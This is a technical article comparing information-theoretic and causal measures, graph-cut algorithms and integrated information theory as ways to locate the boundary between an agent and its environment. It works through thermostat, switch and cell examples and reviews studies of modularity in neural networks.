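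Since X and Y can be whole sides of a border, this measure handles several of the cases above correctly. It gives 1 bit from the signal to the three heaters and 0 in the opposite direction. It gives 0 between the two heaters with a hidden common signal. It also distinguishes the devices that copy each other, where the flow is 1 bit, from those that invert themselves, where it is 0. James and colleagues suspect that information flow confuses pairwise and many-way dependence, just as transfer entropy does. This isn't a problem for whole sides of a border, but it is when someone tries to divide the flow among individual variables.

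The measure fails on the timer example in a different way. Its formula weights interventions by how often their settings normally occur, and the two switches normally agree. The flow from the timer and switches to the light is therefore 0, whereas the causal strength of the two wires is 1 bit. Ay and Polani can recover the missing bit by holding one switch fixed during the experiment, but then the result depends on which variables the experimenter holds fixed. Janzing and colleagues object that it also depends on how the causes influence each other, which should not affect how strongly they influence the target.

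Holding a variable fixed can also create situations that never arise otherwise. In another of Ay and Polani's examples, a relay has two inputs that are always equal, and it copies the first. A second relay does the same when the inputs match, but would copy one of them at random if they differed. The two relays produce identical recordings, but the flow from the first input, with the second input held fixed, is 1 bit for the first relay and 0.31 bits for the second.

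*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes information flow as centred on nodes and causal strength as centred on edges. It illustrates the difference with a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancy, which raises the risk of thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled out exactly, forcing people to take the pill would leave the rate of thrombosis unchanged, so the flow would be zero, but the arrows along both paths would still have positive strengths. Thermostats are designed to produce this kind of cancellation. If cold weather cools a room directly and the heating compensates perfectly, no information flows from the weather to the room, so measuring the link between them by flow alone would give zero because the thermostat works well.

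### Three prices for the thermostat's border

The table prices the thermostat's intended border and, for comparison, a worse one that leaves the actuator outside.

| Measure | Border around S, M, A | Border around S, M |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over pairs | 1.60 bits | 2.84 bits |
| Joint mutual information | 0.468 bits | 0.942 bits |
| Causal strength | 0.556 bits | 1.197 bits |

The pairwise sum is high because it counts the same information repeatedly. The weather shares 0.278 bits with the sensor, 0.266 with the memory and 0.255 with the actuator, for a total of 0.799 bits, and the room adds the same amount. But the memory and actuator get all their information about the weather through the sensor. Adding only the pairs joined by an arrow would give 0.556 bits, though that requires knowing the graph.

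Causal strength gives 0.556 bits because the border cuts two arrows with different targets, and each arrow contributes 0.278 bits. Information flow gives the same total here, with 0.278 bits in each direction.

The remaining gap of 0.088 bits, between 0.556 and 0.468, is the mutual information between the weather and the room. Joint mutual information compares the real system with one in which the device is independent of its surroundings but the weather and the room are still related. Cutting the arrows also removes that relation, because it runs through the device. Causal strength therefore includes a dependence between two variables on the same side of the border.

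All three measures give the intended border a lower value than the border without the actuator, so the choice of measure doesn't affect this comparison. The choice would matter more if the device had ten displays that only repeated the contents of its memory. The pairwise value of the intended border would then rise from 1.60 to 6.92 bits, while the other two values would stay the same.

### Choosing a measure

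Joint mutual information is the best choice when the log is unordered and the graph is unknown, provided there is enough data to estimate it. It measures dependence, so a low value means that the two sides are nearly independent in the recorded conditions, while a high value may mean only that they share a hidden cause. I would use the pairwise sum only to screen a system too large for any other measure, and then check the borders with the lowest sums for synergy.

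Transfer entropy and directed information suit recordings with reliable timestamps when nobody can intervene. They are safest when one side drives the other with little feedback, and least safe in tightly coupled loops. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) notes that intervention is impossible in many systems, so a measure of prediction may be all that is available for them.

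If the graph is known, causal strength is the better measure of what a cut removes. *Direct Effect*, a documentation page for the open-source causal analysis library DoWhy, describes an implementation that estimates an arrow's strength from a graph and data. When a border cuts several arrows that point into the same variable, their strength has to be calculated for the group, because the library's results for single arrows can't simply be added up. This is a problem for search algorithms that expect every link to have a fixed weight.

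An experimenter who can set the variables freely can measure information flow in each direction and collect the responses to rare inputs that causal strength requires. The experimenter must also choose how often to try each setting. If each setting were tried as often as it normally occurs, cutting the wire to an emergency shut-off that almost never operates would have almost no measured effect. Trying each setting equally often would give a larger effect, but it would measure what the connection could do instead of what it normally does.

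In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2021), Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues conclude that different notions of causal influence coexist for good reasons, because they rest on different kinds of intervention. They give the example of three people who write a document in turn, each adding one section. The last writer contributed only a third of the text but could have changed all of it. The whole document should count if a border is meant to show what an agent can control, but only the last section should count if it is meant to show what the agent adds.

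## Finding a minimum cut on a weighted graph

Once every link has a weight, finding the border becomes a search for the cut with the lowest weight. For a small system, a computer can calculate the weight of every possible cut. The thermostat's five variables can be split into two groups in only 15 ways, but forty variables can be split in about 550 billion ways. Fast algorithms avoid this enumeration if the weight of a cut is the sum of fixed weights on the links it crosses. Causal strength meets that condition in the thermostat chain because no two arrows share a target. The links W–S, S–M, M–A and A–R therefore have fixed weights of 0.278, 0.919, 0.919 and 0.278 bits.

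### Maximum flow and seeds

A seed is a variable that the modeller assigns in advance to the agent or to the environment. With one seed on each side, we can treat each link as a pipe whose capacity equals its weight, and calculate how much water can flow from the agent's seed (the source) to the environment's seed (the sink). All the water has to cross every border that separates the two seeds, so the flow can't exceed the smallest capacity of any such border. The max-flow min-cut theorem states that the largest possible flow equals this smallest capacity. The water flow is only an aid to calculation and is different from Ay and Polani's information flow.

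Ford and Fulkerson turned this into a procedure in the 1950s. It finds a route from source to sink on which every pipe has spare capacity, and sends as much water along it as the pipe with the least spare capacity allows. It repeats this with new routes, which may cancel some of the earlier flow by running back along a pipe already in use. When no route remains, the variables that the source can still reach through pipes with spare capacity form one side of a minimum cut. Every pipe leading out of that group must be full, or the variable at its far end would be reachable too.

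To find the thermostat's boundary, we fix the memory (M) inside it and the weather (W) and room (R) outside. We connect W and R to a common sink by edges of unlimited capacity. Sending 0.278 bits along M–S–W, through the sensor (S), and another 0.278 along M–A–R, through the actuator (A), fills the two outer edges. The inner edges each have 0.641 bits of unused capacity, so M can still reach S and A. The minimum cut therefore encloses S, M and A, with a total weight of 0.556 bits. Only three other cuts keep M inside and W and R outside, and their weights are 1.197, 1.197 and 1.838 bits.

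For this method to work, flow must be able to run both ways along each edge. If it could only follow the arrows, M → A → R would be the only open route, and the minimum cut would have a weight of 0.278 bits. The sensor could then go on either side without adding weight, because a directed cut counts only the arrows that lead from the source's side to the sink's. It would count what the agent does to the world and ignore what the agent senses.

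The answer also depends heavily on the seeds. With the memory and the weather as the only seeds, the minimum cut separates only the weather and leaves the room inside the agent. If someone wrongly seeds the sensor inside and the memory outside, the algorithm cuts the edge between them, which has a weight of 0.919 bits, and makes the weather part of the agent. The algorithm cannot reject a bad seed, and the only warning is the cut's high weight. Even in the successful run, the seeds had already assigned three of the five variables.

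### Searching without seeds

Mechthild Stoer and Frank Wagner published an algorithm in the 1990s that finds the cheapest cut of an undirected graph without seeds. It works in phases:

1. Start a group with any node.
2. Add the node with the largest total link weight to the group, and repeat until the group contains every node.
3. Record the cost of separating the last node added from all the others.
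4. Merge the last two nodes added into one, summing their links to each remaining node.
5. Start again on the smaller graph, and stop when only one node is left. The cheapest cut on record is the minimum cut.

Merging the last two nodes of a phase can't make the algorithm miss the minimum weight, because the cut recorded in that phase is the lowest-weight cut that separates them. If the overall minimum cut separates them, the phase has already found its weight. Otherwise both nodes are on the same side of the minimum cut, so that cut still exists after they are merged.

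The phases below are for the thermostat chain. Each starts from the memory and breaks ties in favour of the sensor, then the weather.

| Phase | Order of joining | Node cut off | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M, S, A, W, R | R | 0.278 bits |
| 2 | M, S, A, WR | WR | 0.556 bits |
| 3 | M, S, AWR | AWR | 1.197 bits |
| 4 | M, SAWR | SAWR | 1.838 bits |

The algorithm finds the intended border in the second phase but discards it, because cutting off the room in the first phase had a lower total weight. Cutting off the weather would have the same weight. Either cut separates one variable from the other four, which leaves the device grouped with half its environment.

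A minimum cut without seeds tends to isolate the variable with the weakest connections. If the log also recorded coin tosses in another house, the minimum cut would separate the coin from everything else, with a total weight of zero. Requiring at least two variables on each side would give the right cut for the thermostat chain, because the device's border is the lowest-weight cut that meets this requirement. The rule would fail again if the log included two unrelated coins, since putting both on one side would give a cut of weight zero.

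### Penalising lopsided cuts

The usual remedy is to compare the weight that crosses a border with the total weight on each side. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, use a measure of this kind, the normalised cut, which Shi and Malik introduced for dividing images into regions. For groups X₁ to Xₖ,

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ),

where W is the weight of the links leaving a group, and the volume, vol, adds up the link weights of each of its members. Links inside a group therefore count twice. Suppose we pick a group at random and then follow one of its links, choosing heavier links in proportion to their weight. The chance of leaving the group is the n-cut divided by the number of groups.

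A single variable has no internal links, so all its weight crosses the border and its term in the sum is always 1. This ought to discourage cutting off the weather. On the graph that links every pair of thermostat variables by their mutual information, however, the weather alone scores

0.887/0.887 + 0.887/7.882 = 1.113,

while the intended border scores

1.598/6.995 + 1.598/1.775 = 1.129.

The normalised cut still prefers to remove the weather (or, equally, the room). Using only the arrows leads to a different mistake.

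| Division | All pairs | Arrows only |
|---|---|---|
| W from S, M, A, R | 1.113 | 1.062 |
| W, R from S, M, A | 1.129 | 1.131 |
| W, S from M, A, R | 1.301 | 0.900 |

If we use only the arrows and ignore their weights, the best division runs between the sensor and the memory, cutting one of the strongest links in the system. This division is best because it leaves each side with at least one internal link.

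The intended border scores badly because of the environment. On the graph of all pairs, 90% of the environment's weight crosses that border, compared with only 23% of the device's, because the weather and the room share just 0.088 bits. In the arrows-only graph, they have no link at all. A normalised cut scores well when both groups are cohesive, but the environment here consists of two variables connected only through the device.

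Cold weather also cools a real room directly, but the chain omits this link. Suppose we add a 0.3-bit link between the weather and the room to the arrows-only graph and keep the other weights the same. The intended border then has a normalised cut of 0.612, and the next-lowest is 0.903. Even the plain minimum cut now finds the device without seeds, because isolating the device still means cutting links that total 0.556 bits, while isolating either the weather or the room alone means cutting 0.578 bits.

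Seeds can thus make up for missing cohesion. In the original chain, the weights don't indicate that the weather and the room belong together, so the modeller has to supply that fact. When connections are stronger within each side than between the two sides, the weights may be enough to find the border. They still don't identify which side is the agent, because swapping the labels "inside" and "outside" doesn't change the total weight of an undirected cut.

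### Hallgren's equation of blankets with cuts

In *Markov Blanket Discovery via Minimum Cut*, a short undated draft, Jonas Hallgren argues that finding a Markov blanket and finding a minimum cut are the same problem. He builds a graph in which the edge between each pair of variables is weighted by their mutual information, then runs the Stoer–Wagner algorithm on it. The algorithm takes polynomial time, whereas testing every possible set of variables for independence takes exponential time. His proof that the minimum cut minimizes the information shared between the two sides assumes that the sum of the pairwise mutual information across the cut equals the joint mutual information between the sides. The two quantities differ when there are synergies between variables or when some variables are copies of others.

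Hallgren illustrates the method with a cell described by eight variables. X₁ to X₃ are internal metabolites, X₄ and X₅ are transporters and receptors in the membrane, and X₆ to X₈ are external nutrients and signals. The draft describes the mutual information values as estimates from time series but doesn't identify any data. The pairwise values sum to 5.8 bits among the metabolites and 4.5 bits among the external variables.

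He compares a cut outside the membrane with a cut inside it and prints costs of 1.8 and 2.2 bits. Each of these sums omits a link of 0.2 bits that appears in his own table. The outer cut crosses five links, with a total of

0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 2.0 bits,

and the inner cut comes to 2.4 bits. The outer cut still wins, and it is also the cheapest of all possible cuts on the corrected figures. Cutting off a single variable would cost at least 2.9 bits, so the cell avoids the thermostat's difficulty. Its environment is cohesive.

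Hallgren then identifies X₄ and X₅ as the Markov blanket because they are the inside endpoints of the links in the minimum cut. But those five links also have outside endpoints, X₆, X₇ and X₈, and the minimum cut gives no reason to choose the inner pair over the outer three. Removing X₄ and X₅ from the graph would also break more links than the minimum cut does: its five links, the six links in the inner cut, and the link between X₄ and X₅.

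The membrane variables must also make the inside independent of the outside once their values are known. There is reason to doubt that they do, because every metabolite in the table shares exactly 0 bits with every external variable. A blanket normally separates an inside and an outside that share information. In the thermostat, for example, the memory and the weather share 0.266 bits, which fall to zero once the sensor reading is known. When the inside and the outside are independent to begin with, learning the state of something that depends on both usually makes them dependent.

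Suppose a transporter is open exactly when a metabolite inside the cell and a nutrient outside it are both present, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. The transporter shares 0.311 bits of mutual information with each of them, and they share none with each other, as in Hallgren's table. If the transporter is closed and the metabolite is present, the nutrient must be absent. On average, knowing the transporter's state raises the mutual information between metabolite and nutrient from 0 to 0.189 bits, so the transporter isn't a Markov blanket even though it separates them in the weighted graph.

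If an inside variable and an outside variable each share information with a single on/off boundary variable but none with each other, they always become dependent when the boundary variable's value is known. A boundary variable with more states can avoid this, for example if it consists of two unrelated parts, one connected to the inside and the other to the outside, but then it carries no information across the membrane.

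Hallgren's method may still be useful for proposing candidate borders quickly. Showing that a candidate is a blanket would also require calculating the conditional mutual information between the inside and the outside given the supposed blanket. The draft doesn't include this calculation, which can't be done from pairwise values alone.

### Minimum separators

Maximum flow can find a valid separating set of variables if the causal graph is known and there are seeds on both sides. In *An Algorithm for Finding Minimum d-Separating Sets in Belief Networks*, Acid and de Campos (2013) look for the smallest set that d-separates two variables. D-separation is the standard rule for determining conditional independence from the arrows of a causal graph.

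Their method first discards every variable that isn't one of the two seeds or an ancestor (a direct or indirect cause) of either. Acid and de Campos prove that a separator with no superfluous members contains only such ancestors. In the landing light example, the two switches are independent as long as nobody looks at the light. The light isn't an ancestor of either switch, so the method drops it and correctly returns an empty separator.

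The next step, called moralisation, adds a link between any two remaining parents of a common child and then removes the arrowheads. Van der Zander, Liśkiewicz and Textor (2018), in *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs*, illustrate why these links matter with a study of whether low education raises the risk of diabetes. Family income affects both education and the mother's diabetes, while the mother's genes affect both her own diabetes and her child's. Holding the mother's diabetes fixed blocks one misleading route between education and the child's diabetes, but it opens another by making family income and the mother's genes dependent. Researchers therefore have to account for both the mother's diabetes and her genes, or for family income alone.

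Maximum flow finds a set of links to cut, but the separator is a set of variables, so the last step turns each variable into a link. It splits the variable into an entrance and an exit, joined by an internal link with a capacity of 1. All flow through the variable must use this link, so cutting it blocks the flow. The internal links in the minimum cut identify the variables in the separator. When one side has several seeds, an extra node connects to all their neighbours and acts as a single seed.

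Acid and de Campos give an example of separating two variables in a graph of 18. The Markov blankets of the two variables contain five and six variables. Either blanket would separate them, as would the three parents of one of them. After the irrelevant variables are removed and parents that share a child are linked, a single variable is found to be enough.

When the memory is the inside seed and the weather and room are outside seeds, the method returns the thermostat's sensor and actuator. This distinguishes the device's boundary from its interior, whereas the edge cut returned only the device as a whole.

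The method finds a separator with few variables, but it ignores how noisy the arrows are. Suppose the thermostat has three memory cells in a row and the middle one is the inside seed. The outer two cells separate it from the world just as well as the sensor and the actuator do, and both sets have two members. Acid and de Campos break ties in favour of the set nearest to a chosen seed. Choosing the weather and the room as seeds would select the sensor and the actuator, but that choice is a convention. If the environment contained more variables between the device and those seeds, the same choice would push the boundary further out.

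A modeller can also give the variables different weights. Acid and de Campos suggest the logarithm of the number of values each variable can take, so that two on/off variables have a lower total weight (2 bits) than one variable with eight values (3 bits). The total weight of the boundary variables is the most information they could hold. The amount that crosses the boundary may be much smaller. In the thermostat example, the sensor and actuator have a total weight of 2 bits, while the arrows to the outside world carry 0.556 bits.

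van der Zander and colleagues extend the method to graphs in which double-headed arrows mark hidden common causes. Such arrows are hard to price in an edge cut, but separators need costs only for the variables. The modeller can also exclude variables that nobody can measure or insist on including others. Finding the cheapest separator takes time proportional to at most the cube of the number of variables. Some harmless-looking requirements make the task much harder, however. Deciding whether any separator contains a given set of variables and has no superfluous member is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

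A cut can also be a set of variables. Cai, Zhang and Hao (2017), in *SADA*, define a causal cut as a set of variables whose removal leaves no arrow between the two remaining groups, and they use such sets to break a large search for causes into smaller ones. In one of their examples, removing one variable splits a graph of nine variables, but two variables on opposite sides stay dependent whether or not the removed variable's value is known. So a causal cut is not always a Markov blanket, and treating it as one would repeat the mistake in Hallgren's equation.

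### Cutting up trained neural networks

The largest experiments with normalised cuts are on artificial neural networks, where the connection weights are known exactly. Filan and colleagues asked whether training organises a network into groups of neurons with strong internal links. They treated each neuron as a node and the absolute value of each connection weight as the strength of a link. These weights aren't measured in bits, and the graph leaves out the data the network processes.

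Finding the lowest normalised cut exactly is NP-hard, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering. This method calculates eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the link weights and uses them as coordinates for the neurons. It then groups nearby neurons, here into 12 clusters. To test whether a low score meant anything, they compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. They used 50 copies for most networks and 100 for the large image classifiers.

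The table gives some of their results. The MNIST networks classify handwritten digits and have four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The researchers had pruned 90% of the connections in these networks. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and L₁ regularisation penalises large weights. Each percentage is the n-cut divided by 12, which is roughly the share of a cluster's link weight that leads out of it.

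| Network | Trained n-cut | Mean shuffled n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | 8.88 (74%) | 9.18 (77%) |
| MNIST, dropout | 8.35 (70%) | 9.25 (77%) |
| MNIST, L₁ | 10.06 (84%) | 2.72 (23%) |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 (65%) | 8.21 (68%) |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 2.91 (24.2%) | 2.94 (24.5%) |

Every MNIST network trained plainly or with dropout was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies. The difference was statistically clear but small, and most of the weight crossed between clusters. L₁ regularisation reversed the result. Inception-V3 has a low score mainly because its designers built it from modules, and shuffling its weights hardly changes the score.

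Learning itself seems to contribute to clusterability. Networks trained on random images with random labels, which they failed to learn, were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. When the researchers made the task small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than all 50 of their copies. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to give the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side, so that a network could process the halves separately. These networks were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies than networks shown two images of the same digit.

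The effect disappeared with two clusters, the number needed to separate an agent from its environment. Filan and colleagues tested 40 pruned networks, trained on images of digits or clothing, and none was significantly clusterable. They also ran into the problem of lopsided cuts. Some networks had n-cuts near zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest, so they retrained these networks until the n-cut rose.

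The results also vary with the task. In an earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), every network trained on the clothing pictures was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffled copies. Of the ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, only one was more clusterable than all its copies, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs.

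Later researchers have looked for better ways to form or detect groups. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) examines networks whose neurons have activity-dependent noise. It treats large gaps between successive eigenvalues of the same kind of matrix as a sign of modules, and the gaps give some guidance on how many modules there are. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) investigates whether modules appear after a change of coordinates that mixes the neurons without losing information. If they do, even the best algorithm for cutting between individual neurons may miss them.

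Researchers disagree about whether forcing a network to form modules helps. Filan and colleagues added a penalty that favours clusterable weights and reported little loss of accuracy, although average accuracy on test images fell from 93.4% to 89.6% in the pruned networks. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Haroun (2026) argues that enforcing clusterability reduces accuracy and doesn't give the modules meaningful roles. He instead trains the network to send each input to only a few groups of neurons, some of which come to respond to categories such as dogs or vehicles.

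Recent work on language models relies less on the weights and more on what the network does. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) measures how models respond to small changes in the data distribution. It groups these responses using conductance, which is related to the normalised cut, and obtains 510 clusters. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) links neurons that repeatedly contribute to the same predictions, searches the resulting graph for communities, and tests them by intervention. A community is necessary if disabling it substantially changes the model's prediction, and sufficient if the prediction largely survives when the other neurons of the same type in those layers are disabled. In one case, six neurons, together with four that are always active, were enough to preserve a prediction across six layers. These interventions give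 stronger evidence than a low cut because they show what the group does.

None of these studies isolated an agent. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) is the closest in subject. It penalises long connections in reinforcement-learning networks, then looks for modules that help explain the networks' decisions. These modules are parts of a system that the researchers had already designated as the agent. A graph of only a network's neurons contains no variables for the environment, so no cut through it can separate the agent from its environment.

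## Finding the partition that loses the least information

Joint mutual information avoids the errors of adding up link weights, but it isn't a sum over links, so maximum flow and the Stoer–Wagner algorithm no longer apply. The division with the lowest joint mutual information is called the minimum information partition. An exhaustive search for it must compare all 2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1 divisions of N variables into two groups.

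Hidaka and Oizumi (2017) showed in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* that the partition that loses the least information can be found without checking every possible one. Joint mutual information is submodular, and in 1998 Maurice Queyranne had published a fast, exact method for minimizing symmetric submodular functions.

### Submodularity

A function f that assigns a number to every set of variables is submodular if, for any two sets X and Y,

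f(X) + f(Y) ≥ f(X ∪ Y) + f(X ∩ Y).

An equivalent condition is diminishing returns, meaning that adding a variable to a small set raises f by at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Entropy meets this condition. The thermostat's actuator adds 1 bit of entropy to an empty set but only 0.081 bits to a set that contains the memory. The landing light adds 1 bit to a set containing one switch and nothing to a set containing both switches.

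Let V be the set of all variables and G the group on one side of the border. The loss is

f(G) = I(G; V∖G) = H(G) + H(V∖G) − H(V).

The first term is submodular because entropy is. The second term is also submodular, because taking complements swaps unions and intersections, which leaves the inequality unchanged. The third term is the same for every G, so it cancels from both sides of the inequality. Exchanging the two groups swaps the first two terms and leaves the total the same, so f is symmetric. The proof makes no assumption about the causal graph and holds for any joint distribution.

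### Queyranne's algorithm

Queyranne's algorithm runs through the same phases as Stoer and Wagner's, but uses joint mutual information instead of link weights. Each phase repeatedly adds the variable that shares the most information with the group as a whole, and records the information lost by separating the last variable from all the others. The last two variables, which Queyranne called a pendent pair, then merge into one whose states are the combinations of theirs. Submodularity and symmetry guarantee that no partition separating the pair loses less information than the one just recorded, so merging them is safe here too.

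Suppose a log contains two switches, the landing light they control, and two storage heaters that follow the same unrecorded signal. The phases below start from the first heater and break ties in favour of the first switch, then the second.

| Phase | Order of joining | Cut off | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heater 1, heater 2, switch 1, switch 2, light | light | 1 bit |
| 2 | heater 1, heater 2, switch 1, (switch 2 + light) | switch 2 + light | 1 bit |
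| 3 | heater 1, heater 2, (switches + light) | switches + light | 0 bits |
| 4 | heater 1, (everything else) | everything else | 0.860 bits |

The search finds the natural division in the third phase. A graph of pairwise links could not identify it, because seven cuts in such a graph have zero weight, though six of them lose 1 bit.

The algorithm does no better on the thermostat chain than before. Starting from the memory and breaking ties in favour of the sensor and then the weather, it records losses of 0.278, 0.468, 0.931 and 0.979 bits. The second loss is for the intended border, but the first is lower and comes from splitting off only the room. When the memory is seeded inside the agent and the weather and room outside, the intended border loses the least information, since the alternatives lose at least 0.942 bits.

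### How fast and how exact

Hidaka and Oizumi compared Queyranne's algorithm with an exhaustive search on artificial data, using 10,000 samples for each system. The two methods agreed exactly on every system of up to 16 units, the largest size their computing resources let them search exhaustively. They estimated that an exhaustive search of 40 units would take 123 days, compared with 1 second for Queyranne's algorithm. At 1,000 units, the algorithm took 9,738 seconds (about 2.7 hours). Its running time grew roughly with the cube of the number of units. Dividing a system into three groups instead of two raises the exponent from three to six.

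They also tested whether the search finds a weak point they had built in. They arranged thirty oscillators in a row, each behaving irregularly and influenced by its neighbours, and varied the link between the 20th and 21st from absent to full strength. The stronger the link, the less often the search divided the row there. At full strength they expected a division in the middle because of the row's symmetry, but symmetry also allows a pair of mirror-image solutions that each split off one end.

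"Exact" describes the search and not the estimate of mutual information, which still suffers from sampling error. Hidaka and Oizumi also assumed that their data followed a normal (Gaussian) distribution, for which

I(G; V∖G) = ½ log₂ ( |Σ_G| |Σ_V∖G| / |Σ_V| ),

where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix of the variables named. Their printed formula omits the factor of one half. This doubles every value but leaves the partition with the lowest value unchanged.

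More seriously, the Gaussian formula can miss synergy because it depends only on covariances. In the example above, the landing light has zero covariance with each switch, so the formula would give a loss of 0 bits for separating the light from its switches. The joint measure then makes the same mistake as the pairwise one, although the search is still exact.

### Measures without the guarantee

Joint mutual information ignores time. In *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2018) tried Queyranne's algorithm on two measures that compare a system's past with its present and aren't submodular. The first, stochastic interaction, measures the loss from predicting each group's next state separately, using only that group's own past. For groups G and E, with primes marking the next state,

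SI = H(G′|G) + H(E′|E) − H(G′,E′|G,E).

The second, geometric integrated information, removes only the influences that pass between the groups over time and keeps any correlation between their simultaneous states. If the storage heaters' hidden signal is a fresh coin flip every hour, each heater's past carries no information about the other's future, so the geometric measure is 0 bits. Stochastic interaction is still 0.860 bits because the heaters switch together.

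Kitazono and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated systems of 14 units, 100 for each setting, which were small enough to check the results exhaustively. The algorithm found the right partition every time with stochastic interaction. With the geometric measure, it was right every time on randomly connected systems and 97% of the time on systems made of two unconnected halves.

Even when the algorithm failed, the partition it returned ranked second or third among the thousands possible, and its value was close to the minimum. Such an error hardly matters if only the amount of integrated information is needed, but it makes the border entirely wrong. The algorithm separated one unit from the other thirteen instead of dividing the system into its two halves.

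Exhaustive search is impossible for larger systems, so Kitazono and colleagues compared the algorithm with a random search that gradually concentrates on partitions with low values. The two methods found the same partition in every trial, which used 50 units for stochastic interaction and 20 for the geometric measure. They also agreed on all fifteen one-minute recordings from 64 pairs of electrodes on the brain of an awake macaque. Such results are not guaranteed on other data, so Kitazono and colleagues recommend checking small random subsets exhaustively, then comparing the two methods on larger ones.

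To counter lopsided partitions, an earlier version of integrated information theory divided the loss by the entropy of whichever side had less, much as the normalised cut normalises link weights. Kitazono and colleagues point out that this destroys submodularity even for mutual information, so the guarantee no longer holds. Normalising also fails to favour the intended border in the thermostat example. Splitting off the room still loses only 0.278 bits per bit of entropy, while the intended border loses 0.403. The device's three variables nearly copy one another, so their joint entropy is only 1.16 bits, and dividing by such a small number makes the border's normalised loss large.

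### Integrated information as a causal loss

The minimum information partition comes from integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi and others developed as a theory of consciousness. The theory holds that a conscious system must be a unified whole, and it measures unity by how much information the system loses when divided at the partition that loses the least. Its mathematics applies to any set of interacting units, whether or not the theory is right about consciousness.

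Unlike the measures that Kitazono and colleagues estimated from recordings, the theory's own measure depends on interventions. In the recent versions, the calculation starts from the system's current state and takes the next state that this one most specifically favours. Let p be the probability of that next state. Then sever some of the arrows, feed each open end with a fair coin, and let q be the new probability. The loss is

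φ = p log₂(p/q).

A similar calculation runs backwards to the system's causes, and the final value is the smaller of the two results. Causal strength instead uses how often each source normally takes each value, and it averages over all the states that occur.

A partition in this theory can cut the connections between parts in just one direction. Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, explain that in a unified whole, every part must both constrain the rest and be constrained by it. If one part affects another but is not affected by it, a cut in the reverse direction severs no connections and loses no information, so the system scores zero. Cuts that always severed both directions would not detect this one-way dependence.

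By this standard, the thermostat chain has no integrated information, and neither does any group of variables within it. If the sensor reads the room temperature, the chain becomes part of a loop, but the only set of variables that can all influence one another is the whole loop, including the room. The device alone is still a one-way chain from sensor to memory to actuator. A procedure that selects the most integrated set would therefore count the heated room as part of the agent.

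### Three noisy copiers

In the October preprint *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, Tanabe (2026) gives two example networks small enough to work through by hand. Each has three units, all of them on. At each step, every unit copies the state of one unit, with a 75% chance of copying correctly. In the first network, each unit copies the next in a cycle. In the second, two units copy each other and the third copies itself.

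From this starting state, the two networks give exactly the same prediction. Each unit will be on with probability 0.75, independently of the others, so all three will be on with probability 0.75³ = 0.422. Severing an arrow replaces one factor of 0.75 with 0.5. If a partition severs k arrows of the cycle, the loss is therefore

φ = k × 0.422 × log₂(0.75/0.5) = 0.247k.

The theory measures the loss in ibits, which are bits weighted by the probability of the state. The raw loss rises with every connection cut, so without a correction, the partition with the smallest loss would always be one that cuts a single connection. The theory therefore divides the loss by the number of connections the partition would cut if every unit were connected to every other. A partition may have more than two groups, and it cuts each group's incoming connections, outgoing connections or both.

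| Arrows of the cycle severed | Loss | Most possible connections severed | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 2 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 5 | 0.099 |
| 3 | 0.740 | 6 | 0.123 |

The method selects the partition that severs two arrows. It uses the normalised value only to choose the partition, then reports that partition's raw loss, which Tanabe gives as 0.4936 ibits. He proves that the selected partition severs exactly two arrows in any cycle of more than two units, and for two units a tie-breaking rule gives the same answer.

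The second network scores 0 because separating the pair from the third unit cuts no connections. The pair alone scores 0.658 ibits, so a search through all groups would correctly pick it out. Tanabe wanted to show that expected free energy, which some models of behaviour use to rate predicted futures, can't determine integrated information. The same example shows that a border can't be drawn from the prediction a system makes in a single state. An intervention reveals the difference between the two networks. If an experimenter switches on only the third unit, then in the cycle the unit that copies it will probably be on next, while in the second network the third unit itself will probably stay on.

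A 2026 revision of the theory caps a system's integrated information at the surprise of the favoured next state, −log₂ p, which is zero when that state is certain. As copying becomes more reliable, the score of the three-unit cycle rises to 0.822 ibits at a reliability of 83%, then falls to zero when copying is perfect, even though severing two of the arrows would then lose 2 ibits. If this score were used to identify agents, improving a controller's parts could eventually make it stop counting as one.

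The search also takes a lot of computation. To check his proof, Tanabe listed every distinct way of severing connections and found 22 for three units, 7,896 for six and 510,313 for eight. Eight units can be divided into two groups in only 127 ways.

### Borders around simulated agents

The minimum information partition is the division of a given system that loses the least information. To delimit an agent, the theory also searches over candidate groups of units. It finds the minimum information partition of each group, selects the group whose partition loses the most information, and takes that group's boundary as the agent's. Queyranne's algorithm can speed up the search for partitions in some versions, but Kitazono and colleagues note that the search over groups can't be written as a submodular problem.

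Marshall and colleagues applied this approach to models of biological systems in 2017. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018) explain in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* that interventions are used because correlations alone don't show whether the system or its environment produced them.

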